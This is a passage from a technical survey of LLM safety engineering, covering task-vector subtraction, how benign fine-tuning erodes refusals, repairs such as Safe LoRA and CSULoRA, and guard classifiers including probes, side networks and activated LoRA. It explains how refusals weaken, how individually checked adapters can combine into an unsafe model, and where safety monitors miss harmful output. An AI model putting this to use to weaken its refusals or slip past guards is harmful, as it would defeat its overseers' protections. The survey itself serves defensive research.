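Plain subtraction works less well on a newer model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that it fails to reduce toxicity effectively in Llama-2-7B. The paper's explanation is that a toxic task vector shares a component with the vectors of unrelated tasks, so subtracting enough to remove the toxicity also damages other abilities. Its proposed remedy is to compare the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels, and subtract only what is unique to the toxic one. This reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on reasoning and general knowledge.

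Neither toxicity experiment can show whether subtraction erases a behaviour or only suppresses it, because a model that rarely writes toxic text gets the same score as one that has lost the ability. A better test would be to train the edited model briefly on toxic text and see whether the behaviour returns faster than it appears in a model that never had it. Image experiments by Ilharco and colleagues hint that part of an ability survives subtraction. The team subtracted task vectors for eight recognition tasks, such as reading house numbers, from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the largest version, average accuracy on the subtracted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, still above the 5% or so that guessing would score.

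For ordinary refusal training, the evidence for suppression is stronger. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model answer harmful requests again. Since harmless data can't teach it the harmful content, the model must have kept that knowledge.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained an adapter for Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 instructions and answers from Alpaca, a general dataset with no deliberately harmful examples. The adapter raised the model's attack success rate from 3.03% to 86.67%. However, any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and GPT-4 rated the adapted model's answers at only 2.25 on average on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, so many of the new answers were evidently not very harmful.

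One reason this can happen is that the training loss rewards good answers to the task examples and has no term that preserves refusals. Suppose a safety-trained model gives "Sorry" a logit of 4 and "Sure" a logit of 1 for the witness request, so "Sorry" is 95% likely. Thousands of examples that open with a direct answer could teach the adapter to add 4 to the logit of "Sure" on every prompt. "Sure" is then 73% likely for the witness request. For the landlord letter, where "Sure" already had a logit of 4 and "Sorry" a logit of 1, the probability of "Sure" rises from 95% to almost 100%, so a developer who tests only ordinary requests won't notice the problem.

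The size of the effect varies widely. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning raised average harmful rates from 1–5% to 19–31% on two model architectures. But Hsu and colleagues saw a rise of only about three percentage points when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Alpaca at a suitable learning rate.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that harmless training can also make a model safer. The team, at Canada's National Research Council, trained adapters for four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, though the researchers don't know why. Only the smallest model, with one billion parameters, ended up less safe on average. Qwen-3-4B gave harmful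 answers to 27% of the prompts before training and 8.5% after training on school mathematics.

Some of the apparent harm came from how the judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled answers. Models trained on multiple-choice questions often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these letters unsafe. The results also depended on the test prompts. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B became safer on one collection of prompts and less safe on another.

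### The Safe LoRA projection

Safe LoRA repairs a finished task adapter without any training or data. It needs two versions of the model: the aligned one that the adapter was trained on, and the pretrained one from before instruction and safety training. For each adapted matrix, it computes the change that this training made:

V = W(aligned) − W(pretrained)

Hsu and colleagues assume that updates in line with V are safe and that updates far from it may not be. They therefore look for the combination of V's columns that comes closest to each column u of the adapter's update ΔW. Call the combination Vz, where z is the list of amounts. At the closest point, the leftover u − Vz is at right angles to every column of V, which gives:

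Vᵀ(u − Vz) = 0

z = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀu

Vz = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀu

The matrix in front of u on the last line is the projection, Ĉ. The product ĈΔW projects every column of the update at once.

Suppose V has a single column, (3, 4). For an update u = (2, 1), VᵀV is 25 and Vᵀu is 10, so the projection is 10/25 times (3, 4), or (1.2, 1.6). For u = (4, −2), the projection is (0.48, 0.64). Projecting every update would weaken performance on the task, so Safe LoRA computes the cosine similarity between each layer's update and its projection. The similarity is 0.89 for the first update and 0.18 for the second. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA keeps the first update and replaces the second with its projection, (0.48, 0.64).

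This exact version runs into trouble on square matrices, such as the two that Hsu and colleagues adapted in each block of Llama-2-7B. If V is square and has full rank, its columns span the whole output space, every update is already a combination of them, and the projection removes nothing. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report that the exact version worked, so V must have lacked full rank or the computed inverse was inaccurate. They prefer a faster formula, which took 0.0086 seconds to compute instead of 2.17:

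C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. The formula also rescales the update, so it is not a true projection. Along a direction in which V has strength s, it multiplies the update by s²/‖V‖. If s is 0.5 and ‖V‖ is 5, only 5% of the update remains, so the formula can nearly delete a layer's update.

On the Alpaca adapter, Safe LoRA lowered attack success from 86.67% to 6.67% and raised the MT-Bench score from 5.06 to 5.62. A task the model had not mastered before training is a harder test, because the repair could undo what the model learned. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2 to summarise dialogues, with some harmful examples mixed in. Training raised the summary score from 34% to 50.66%, and the repair lowered it only to 49.79% while cutting attack success from 45.45% to 8.79%. The repair required changing about 11% of the layers in Llama-2 and about 35%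 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where attack success fell only from 20.61% to 10.30%.

### Outside tests of Safe LoRA

The tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues were less favourable. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on school mathematics, the most accurate version with Safe LoRA cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2%, while accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.8%. The safest version cut harmful answers to 2.5%, but its accuracy fell to 49.7%. On Qwen-3-4B, Safe LoRA improved both accuracy and safety in mathematics. On Qwen-3-8B trained on science questions, it made both worse. Even in the most accurate version, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 75.9% and harmful answers rose from 5.7% to 9.7%.

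*SafeGene* (2026), which proposes a competing method, found an average attack success rate of 40.63% on Qwen2.5-7B even after Safe LoRA was applied. It ran Safe LoRA with default settings, which may partly explain the high rate. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0 in its comparison on Llama and Qwen models. If operators have to tune the threshold, they need harmful test prompts and a reliable judge, so the repair requires more data than it first appears to.

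A deeper problem is that V contains everything the model learned between the two versions, including how to hold a conversation. Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety region in the weights, and they argue that filters of this type also suppress general learning. This would explain the lost accuracy in some tests, but not the gains in others.

### Softer repairs and pruning

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrink the suspicious parts of an update instead of projecting them away. They keep only V's strongest directions, enough to hold 95% of its energy (the sum of its squared entries), which avoids the difficulty with square matrices. They then split the adapter's update into four parts. One lies within V's main directions on both the input and the output side, two lie within them on one side only, and one lies outside on both. The first part stays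 unchanged. Each of the others is multiplied by:

1/(1 + E/R)

E is the energy of that part, and R is the energy of the unchanged part plus 5% of the total energy. Suppose the unchanged part has an energy of 20, the two mixed parts have 10 each and the outside part has 60. The total is 100, so R is 20 + 5 = 25, and the mixed parts keep 71% of their size while the outside part keeps 29%. No part shrinks below about 5% of its original size. The formula has no threshold to tune, but the 5% in R is still a choice.

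To test it, they trained adapters on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful ones, because they had found the damage from harmless data alone too inconsistent to study. Their comparison includes SPLoRA, which deletes the updates of suspicious layers, SaLoRA, which adds a fixed safety module before training, and RESTA, which adds a safety task vector to the finished model. The instruction score is the average of four accuracy measures on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey precise constraints. All figures are percentages.

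| Version | Attack success, Llama-3.2-3B | Instruction score | Attack success, Gemma-3-4B | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.69 | 73.57 | 2.50 | 76.50 |
| Task adapter, no repair | 60.58 | 82.96 | 48.85 | 84.42 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.12 | 80.89 | 4.04 | 85.06 |
| SPLoRA | 52.31 | 81.21 | 50.19 | 86.77 |
| SaLoRA | 40.58 | 81.59 | 54.62 | 85.00 |
| RESTA | 5.19 | 66.47 | 6.54 | 63.57 |
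| CSULoRA | 1.73 | 79.20 | 1.35 | 85.78 |

CSULoRA is clearly the best of these on both models, while Safe LoRA works on Gemma and fails on Llama. But attacks were counted as successful whenever the answer contained no refusal phrase, and nobody checked whether those answers were harmful. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that V is only a rough proxy for safety.

CSULoRA did much worse when a rival team tested it. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) applied it to adapters for eight domains, including medicine, law and chemistry, using instruction-tuned models and the pair of versions it requires. Average attack success fell only from 54.14% to 43.63% with CSULoRA, and to 46.78% with SPLoRA. The team had a reason to prefer its own method, and the training data and test prompts were different, so this does not refute the earlier result. But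 it makes an attack success rate of 1 or 2% on a new adapter look unlikely.

Arazzi and colleagues also offer an explanation. They trained pairs of adapters on the same subject, with and without added safety data, and compared the differences. The correction that made one subject's adapter safe was almost at right angles to the correction for another, with an average cosine of 0.028, so a single V can't match all of them. Their method, NeWTral, is a neural network that learns from such pairs and computes a separate correction for each adapter. It cut average attack success from 71.39% to 10.46%, but each base model needs its own trained network. These adapters ran on pretrained models with no refusal training, so the result shows that NeWTral can supply missing safety behaviour. It is weaker evidence that NeWTral can restore refusals that a task adapter has weakened.

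In *S3LoRA*, Ao and Rumchurn (2025) use only the adapter, without V or a second version of the model. They first normalise each layer's update so that a few extreme rows don't dominate. They then measure how far the update concentrates in one direction by dividing its strength in its strongest direction by the sum of its strengths in all directions. Strengths of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give 0.6, while 3, 3, 2 and 2 give 0.3. Finally, they set the updates of the ten layers with the highest scores to zero, which leaves those layers with the base model's weights.

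For Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Alpaca, Ao and Rumchurn report an attack success rate of 25.31% without a repair, 7.54% with Safe LoRA and 4.75% with S3LoRA. On a dataset of agent tasks, the drop was smaller, from 21.15% to 16.34%, and SPLoRA did slightly better. These are their own measurements, and they are hard to compare with other studies because even the unrepaired baselines differ. For the same model with an unrepaired adapter trained on Alpaca, Hsu and colleagues measured 86.67%.

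Concentration is also a questionable sign of danger. A rank-1 adapter has only one direction, so every layer gets the maximum score and the layers can't be ranked. A good refusal adapter could be highly concentrated too, and an operator who ran S3LoRA on it might delete the layers that produce refusals. Ao and Rumchurn concede that the link between concentration and risk is an assumption.

Public models may also be harder to repair than the ones researchers damage on purpose. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested RESTA on eight fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B published by other people. RESTA raised the average safety score only from 50.9 to 56.7 out of 100, and the paper's own method raised it to 59.3.

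### Adding adapters together

For a single matrix, combining adapters is simple addition, since (W + Δ1 + Δ2)x equals Wx + Δ1x + Δ2x. But a model applies nonlinear functions between one matrix and the next. One of the simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Take the input x = (1, 1) and these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

W = [−1 0; 0 3]

Δ1 = [1 0; 0 0]

Δ2 = [0 1; 0 0]

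The next layer multiplies the first number it receives by −5 and the second by 1, then adds them.

| Weights | First layer's result | After ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| W + Δ1 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| W + Δ2 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| W + Δ1 + Δ2 | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | −2 |

Each adapter alone leaves the output at 3, but both together change it to −2. Without ReLU, the output would be 8 for the base model, 3 with either adapter and −2 with both, so each adapter would subtract 5 and the pair would subtract 10. With ReLU, neither adapter alone changes the output because neither raises the first number above zero. If the output were a score for refusing, a tester who tried the adapters one at a time would find no difference from the base model. Current language models mostly use smoother functions than ReLU, but these are also nonlinear.

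Adding ordinary task updates often works well. When Ilharco and colleagues added the updates for two of the eight CLIP tasks, the resulting single model had 98.9% of the accuracy of separately trained models. The figure fell to 91.2% when they added all eight.

A safety adapter can conflict with a task adapter when the two are combined. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) resolves these conflicts in favour of the task by removing the parts of the safety adapter that interfere with the task adapter's directions, then adding the rest. In its tests, some general merging methods gave slightly lower harmfulness scores but reduced task accuracy more.

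Checking each adapter's safety separately is not enough. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed that adapters that pass such checks individually can make a model unsafe when they are merged.

### How many combinations to test

An operator with 20 adapters can test each one alone in 20 runs. There are 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18/6 = 1,140 triples. If one run takes ten minutes, the pairs take 32 hours and the triples almost eight days. Testing all 1,048,575 combinations would take about 20 years. If the operator replaces one adapter, 19 pairs and 171 triples need retesting. These counts assume that every adapter is added at full strength, although an operator can scale each one up or down. A public collection of 10,000 adapters, the size Ding uses as an example, would have almost 50 million pairs.

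The operator can avoid most of this work by limiting which combinations the engine will load. If every request uses the safety adapter and exactly one of 19 task adapters, there are only 19 combinations, and the operator can test them all in a little over three hours. Customers who want two task adapters at once would have to wait until somebody has tested that pair with the safety adapter on.

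## Can the base model's own computation do the filtering?

A separate guard model repeats work that the base model has already done. If the tenant pastes in a 5,000-token lease and asks for the letter to the landlord, the base model passes all 5,000 tokens through its blocks before it writes a word, and the guard passes the same tokens through its own blocks to produce one label. A guard as large as the base model doubles the computation spent on the input. Operators often choose a smaller guard to save time, but Krishna and colleagues point out that smaller guards tend to perform worse.

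A filter can instead reuse the base model's weights, which saves memory. Reusing the model's hidden states or KV cache saves computation as well.

### Borrowing the weights

*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança et al., 2024) describes a guard for phones, which rarely have enough memory for two language models. The guard and the base model share one set of fixed weights. To check a text, the phone switches on a rank-32 adapter on the query and key matrices and replaces the final output matrix with a small classification head. The head turns the hidden state into one score for harm in general and 14 scores for particular kinds of harm, such as self-harm or privacy violations. The adapter is off during generation, so the answers are exactly those of the base model.

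The training data came from BeaverTails-30k, a collection of about 30,000 pairs of prompts and answers. Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, wrote the answers, and crowdworkers labelled each pair. On the test pairs, the adapter for Llama-3.1-8B flagged 88% of the harmful ones and 15% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion weights, flagged 52% of the harmful ones and 3% of the harmless ones. The area under the precision-recall curve is a fairer comparison because these trade-offs are very different and it covers all thresholds. The adapter scored 0.95 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.89.

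The adapter had the advantage of training on the same dataset. A version of Llama Guard 2 with the same advantage came closer, with an F1 score of 0.85 against the adapter's 0.88. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful items that the filter flags:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The adapter and head have about 10 million weights, which take up 20 MB at 16 bits per weight. An 8-billion-weight guard takes up 16 GB.

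Results on other datasets were much worse. On prompts from OpenAI's moderation test set, the adapter flagged 56% of the harmful ones and 51% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished them at that threshold. Llama Guard 3 flagged 79% of the harmful prompts and 17% of the harmless ones. The adapter's 51% figure is rough because it is the median of three training runs that differed by up to 29 points, and it is hard to reconcile with the 83% precision reported with it. Elesedy and colleagues suspect that BeaverTails has a low threshold for labelling content unsafe. On ToxicChat, which contains real conversations from a chatbot demo, the adapter caught only 41% of the harmful examples and Llama Guard 3 caught 21%.

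LoRA-Guard saves memory, but it has to process the whole conversation again with its adapter on. The adapter changes the keys and values, so LoRA-Guard can't reuse the ones cached while the model generated the answer.

An engine could give the adapter the base model's cache despite the mismatch. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) tested this shortcut with ordinary task adapters and found that quality fell on mathematics. Converting the cached keys and values with an extra matrix took more computation than using them unchanged and gave no better results.

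### Linear probes

A linear probe avoids the second pass by reading hidden states that the base model computes in any case. To build one, a developer runs labelled texts through the base model, saves one hidden state h for each, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b:

P(harmful) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, and training gave w = (1.2, −0.4, 0.6) and b = −1. If the witness request produces h = (2, −1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 2.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 2.1 and the probability is 0.89. If the landlord request produces (0.5, 1, 0.5), the sum is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38.

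The developer must also choose which block to take the hidden state from. Krishna and colleagues tried seven depths in Qwen2.5-7B. Each hidden state in that model has 3,584 numbers, so computing a score takes 7,168 operations, counting multiplications and additions separately. The base model's pass over a 500-token text takes 7.17 trillion operations.

A probe adds little computation, but this limits what it can detect. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 if a document reports a rise in sales and 0 if it reports a fall, and a second number does the same for a summary of the document. The summary is wrong when the two numbers differ. If the probe has weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, the two wrong cases score w₁ + b and w₂ + b, and the two correct cases score b and w₁ + w₂ + b. Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so no threshold can have both wrong cases above it and both correct cases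 below it. The probe can catch the error only if the base model has already computed something that indicates whether the two numbers differ.

A probe also relies on the base model staying the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept probes fixed while adapters changed the model. One adapter was trained on Alpaca's general instructions and two on safety data. The paper compared the adapters by the highest ratio, across layers, of the probe's false refusal rate to its target. After equal amounts of training, this ratio was always higher with the safety adapters than with the general one. One safety dataset overlapped with the test data, but the result also held for the other, which did not.

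At layer 12, the probe also caught more of the harmful prompts after safety training, and the hidden states of harmless prompts had moved slightly towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. The paper suggests this shift as the cause but does not prove it. If all scores rise by about the same amount, a higher threshold would fix the problem. In any case, an operator who adds a refusal adapter to a model with a probe should measure the probe's false refusals again.

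### Side networks

Krishna and colleagues compared linear probes with two larger classifiers that also leave the base model's computation unchanged. One is a chain of bottleneck layers that runs in parallel with the base model. At each block, a small layer compresses the base model's hidden state to 32 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result. The nonlinear function lets the classifier detect combinations such as the sales mismatch.

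The other is a ladder side network, a small version of the base model with hidden states one-sixteenth as wide and half as many attention heads. It takes in the base model's hidden states at every layer, and its own attention can combine information from different tokens. The team first trained it to imitate the base model's output, which took up to two days on eight GPUs, and then trained it as a classifier.

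They compared these classifiers with two kinds of separate guard. The small guard had 25 to 51 million weights, about as many as the side network, but received only the text. The full-size guard was the base model with a LoRA adapter, so it needed a second pass. In another method, which required no training, the engine added a question after the text asking whether the text was harmful, and the base model answered.

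The table gives AUC scores for two of the four base models. ToxiGen tests for subtle hate speech, AEGIS2.0 for unsafe prompts, BeaverTails for unsafe answers, and SummEdits for summaries that contradict their source.

| Base model | Classifier | ToxiGen | AEGIS2.0 | BeaverTails | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | small separate guard | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| | question to the base model | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
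| | linear probe | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| | bottleneck layers | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| | ladder side network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| | full-size separate guard | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | small separate guard | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| | question to the base model | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| | linear probe | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| | bottleneck layers | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
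| | ladder side network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| | full-size separate guard | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

On Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ladder network matches or beats the full-size guard on every task. On Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B, the full-size guard is slightly better on every task. The ladder network adds 0.77% to the number of operations on Qwen2.5-7B and the bottleneck layers add 0.18%, while the full-size guard adds 100%.

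The advantage over the small guard is smaller for ordinary moderation than for summaries. On unsafe prompts, the AUC rises from 0.90 to 0.93, so the share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order falls from 10% to 7%. The gain is large on SummEdits, where the small guard is not far above chance. The linear probe does much worse on SummEdits with Mistral than with Qwen, and with Mistral it is also worse than the small guard at detecting unsafe answers. Good results on one model are therefore weak evidence that a probe will work well on another.

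Krishna and colleagues trained each classifier separately for each dataset and tested it on held-out examples from the same dataset. LoRA-Guard also did well on that kind of test but did poorly on outside data. Krishna and colleagues also left existing guard models such as Llama Guard out of their comparison, and they reported only AUC scores, not miss rates.

Operation counts also understate the delay. On a batch of 32 texts of 1,000 tokens each, the ladder network increased the time for a pass through Qwen2.5-7B from 1.960 to 2.065 seconds, or about 5%. The team had not optimised the code for speed, so the delay may be reducible. They timed only single passes over complete texts, not the token-by-token decoding that takes much of the time in a chat.

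### Mixing the logits

A side network can also change the answer, if the engine mixes its logits with those of the base model in proportions set by λ. Averaging logits amounts to taking a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities:

mixed probability ∝ (base probability)^λ × (safety probability)^(1 − λ)

In the earlier witness example, the base model gives "Sure" a logit 3 higher than "Sorry", and the safety network gives "Sorry" a logit 5 higher than "Sure". In the mixture, the logit for "Sorry" exceeds the logit for "Sure" by 5(1 − λ) − 3λ, or 5 − 8λ. "Sorry" was 73% likely at λ = 0.5. It is 86% likely at 0.4 and 97% likely at 0.2.

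An operator could mix the logits of two complete models in the same way, but both would have to run for every token. A side network needs far less compute, although writing a good answer is much harder for a small network than producing one score. The first ladder network Krishna and colleagues tried wrote poor answers. They trained an improved one at λ = 0.5, so that it learned to correct the base model's logits instead of producing whole answers alone. At its best setting, λ = 0.4, it reduced the StrongREJECT score by only 45% and kept 91% of the MT-Bench score. Answer quality fell quickly at lower values of λ.

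Adding a gate improved the results considerably. The gate was a ladder classifier, trained on AEGIS2.0, that set λ to 1 for prompts it labelled safe and to 0 for the rest. In the table below, JailbreakBench scores are the percentage of safe answers to 100 harmful requests, and MMLU scores are also percentages.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench |
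|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15 |
| LoRA safety training | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Improved side network with gate | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74 |
| Copy of last two blocks with gate | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55 |

With the gate, the improved side network matches LoRA on StrongREJECT and loses 0.18 points on MT-Bench, compared with 0.70 for LoRA. The classifier and side network together add under 2% to the number of operations. The copied blocks preserve more ability but add almost 8%, and they made a forward pass 7% slower in a timing test without the gate.

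The remaining losses set a minimum for how often the gate was wrong. When the classifier labels a prompt safe, the model gives exactly the base model's answer, because λ is 1 and the tests always picked the most likely token. For the MMLU score to fall from 51.20 to 48.69, the classifier must therefore have flagged at least 2.5% of the questions, or about 350 of some 14,000. The true number is probably higher, since many flagged questions would get the same mark either way. Krishna and colleagues did not test harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as the landlord letter, and the classifier would presumably flag more of those.

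At λ = 0, the side network answers flagged prompts without the base model's logits, so the StrongREJECT score of 0.04 may partly reflect poorly written answers, as the first ladder network's score did. The gain might also be much smaller on a model that already refuses most harmful requests, which Zephyr-7B does not.

### Activated LoRA

Asking the base model a question after the text has an attractive property: the engine can reuse the whole KV cache, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. The answers were unreliable, with an AUC of only 0.57 for unsafe answers on Qwen2.5-7B. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, keep the question at the end but train an adapter to answer it. The IBM team's adapter switches on at a short trigger sequence placed after the text, usually three or four tokens that name the task. For each adapted matrix, the model computes:

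before the trigger: h = Wx

from the trigger on: h = (W + ΔW)x

The cache stays valid because the adapter doesn't change the computation for tokens before the trigger. In the first block, these tokens have the same input vectors and weights as in the base model, so their queries, keys and values are the same. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the block's outputs for these tokens are the same too. Those outputs are the inputs to the second block, so the same argument applies there and in each later block. Greenewald and colleagues prove this for any number of blocks.

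If the adapter checks a prompt first, the base model can also reuse the prompt's cache and start writing. Only the tokens from the trigger onwards, including the verdict, have adapted keys and values, which the base model can't use. If the conversation needs to include the verdict, the engine has to process those few tokens again.

Now suppose the cache holds 5,000 tokens and the trigger and instruction add 20. Ignoring constants such as the number of blocks, the attention work before the first output token is:

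activated LoRA: 5,000 × 20 = 100,000 operations

ordinary LoRA: (5,000 + 20)² = 25,200,400 operations

The ratio is about 252. Work in the feed-forward layers is proportional to the number of tokens processed, so it differs by almost the same ratio, 5,020 tokens to 20. The activated adapter also needs extra cache for only 20 tokens. At 120 kilobytes per token, roughly the figure for Llama-3.1-8B, the extra cache is 2.4 MB instead of 602 MB. Five different checks of the same text would take 500,000 attention operations with activated adapters and 126 million with ordinary ones.

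### What the saving is worth in practice

vLLM normally labels the cached blocks of each adapter with the adapter's identity, so that no other model uses them by mistake. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, changed the engine to leave that label off for tokens before the trigger. They then had a base model write an answer and an adapter write a 16-token evaluation of it, on models with 8, 70 and 123 billion parameters.

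With prompts of 65,000 tokens, the evaluation finished up to 58 times faster than with an ordinary adapter, and its first token arrived over 100 times sooner. Part of the gain came from shorter queues, since long prefills for ordinary adapters hold up other requests. The gain is smaller for short prompts. In earlier timings by Greenewald and colleagues, activated adapters were 2 to 7 times faster with 250-token prompts. The engine still has to generate the 16 tokens one at a time, and no cache can remove that step. A safety check that outputs a single letter would spend less time on decoding.

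These figures cover only the evaluation step. The base model takes as long as before to write its answer, so the user sees a smaller improvement overall. The baseline is an ordinary adapter that reprocesses the entire conversation, which is an inefficient way to run a filter. Neither study timed activated LoRA against a small guard model or a probe. The speedup also shrinks when many long requests arrive at once, because the engine runs out of memory and overwrites cached blocks before the adapter can use them.

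An ordinary adapter can change the keys and values of the witness request itself, so that later tokens can pick out the words about frightening a witness more easily. An activated adapter has to find the same information in keys and values that the base model computed for a different purpose. Greenewald and colleagues suggest that this is why activated adapters sometimes need a higher rank. The speed tests used rank 32 for activated adapters and rank 8 for ordinary ones, and the difference had little effect on speed.

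The effect on accuracy is less clear. Greenewald and colleagues trained both kinds of adapter for seven tasks on four models and found that ordinary LoRA scored 0.6 points higher on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Activated adapters averaged 3.1 points higher on the four multiple-choice tasks but 5.4 points lower on the three free-text tasks, although one Hindi writing task on two of the models accounts for that entire loss. Some of the test sets had fewer than 20 questions. Li and colleagues also describe a slight loss on more complex tasks, such as those with outputs of several tokens.

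If that pattern holds, activated LoRA suits detectors, which choose a label, better than correctors, which generate text. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) does use it for correctors, however.

### IBM's safety adapters

Greenewald and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector in both forms for Granite 3.2 8B, an open IBM model. The detector outputs "Y" if a prompt is a jailbreak and "N" if it isn't. They tested it on 3,282 prompts from datasets not used in its training.

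| Detector | Accuracy | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activated LoRA | 92.5% | 86.3% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 94.3% | 89.8% | 1.1% |

The activated detector missed 13.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 10.2% for the ordinary one, so about a third more got through. The team describes this as very little difference. The accuracy figures imply that around half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, so the activated detector missed about 225 and the ordinary one about 167. Whether a faster check is worth the extra misses depends on what other filters the operator has.

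In its model card for the *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct* activated adapter, IBM describes the detector as experimental and aimed mainly at social engineering, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. It could therefore miss other styles of jailbreak more often. The card for the ordinary adapter for the same model lists its training data as jailbreaks written by language models and public collections of jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

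IBM has also released four adapters for a newer, smaller model, granite-4.0-micro. According to IBM's *Granite Guardian Library*, the Guardian Core adapter gives a yes-or-no verdict on prompts and answers for risks such as violence, social bias and jailbreaking, and checks for some kinds of invented facts. IBM describes the adapters as LoRA adapters, not activated ones. If they work as ordinary LoRA does, they need a fresh pass over the conversation, as LoRA-Guard does.

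### An adapter that runs alongside the answer

An activated adapter checks a text at one point. To check an answer at every token, the engine would have to add the trigger and run the adapter again each time. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) instead describes ToRA, a design that runs an adapter continuously beside the base model. ToRA relies on the GPU having spare computing power when it decodes for a single user, because it spends most of each step fetching weights from memory. Once the GPU has fetched a weight matrix to multiply one vector, it can multiply a second vector in little extra time.

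In ToRA, the base model and the safety check share the lower 14 of the 28 blocks in Qwen3-0.6B. The base model's vector then continues as normal, so the model's answer does not change, while a copy goes through the same upper blocks with rank-8 adapters on the feed-forward matrices. The copy uses the base model's cached keys and values for earlier tokens, and the engine discards the copy's own keys and values after each step. Reusing the cache this way hurt ordinary adapters, but ToRA's adapters also train with the base model's cache, so they learn to work with it. A small head turns the copy's final hidden state into a harm score.

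Zibakhsh and colleagues compared ToRA with SingProbe, Ant Group's hidden-state classifier, and with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard that also scores every token. F1 scores are averages over eight sets of answers and nine sets of prompts. The detection column gives the percentage of unsafe answers caught during generation, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe ones.

| Filter | F1, answers | F1, prompts | Unsafe answers detected | Added time per token | Added memory |
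|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 80.4 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 85.9% | 2,049 MiB |
| SingProbe | 77.6 | 83.0 | 71.8 | 1.6% | 6.3 MiB |
| ToRA | 81.4 | 86.3 | 83.6 | 3.5% | 9.3 MiB |

The times are for a context of about 2,000 tokens and the memory figures for about 8,000. ToRA catches nearly as many unsafe answers as the separate guard and uses little more time and memory than the probe. It also typically flags them after five unsafe tokens, compared with seven for the other two. With a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, though, ToRA detects only 59.5% of unsafe answers and the separate guard 61.0%.

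The accuracy comparison is somewhat uneven because ToRA was trained on the official training sets of several datasets that also supplied the tests, while the team used the other two filters as released. The team also used Qwen3Guard-Stream to mark where unsafe content began in ToRA's training answers. But on tests from sources outside ToRA's training data, ToRA still beat Qwen3Guard-Stream by 2.7 points on answers and 0.9 on prompts, so the overlap between training and test sources can't explain the whole result.

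The speed depends heavily on the custom GPU code. Without it, the same arrangement slowed decoding by 15 to 52%, even with a shared cache. All the tests used a very small base model and one request at a time. A server that batches many requests already uses much of the spare computing power, so the overhead from the extra vectors would probably be higher there than 3.5%.

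## How do separate models block or rewrite what the base model says?

A guard model needs only text, so an operator can use the same one with several base models. The guard usually checks an answer together with its prompt, because the same words can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. "He leaves home at six every morning" is harmless in reply to a question about a milkman's routine, but not in reply to someone who wants to find a witness.

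### From a policy to a decision

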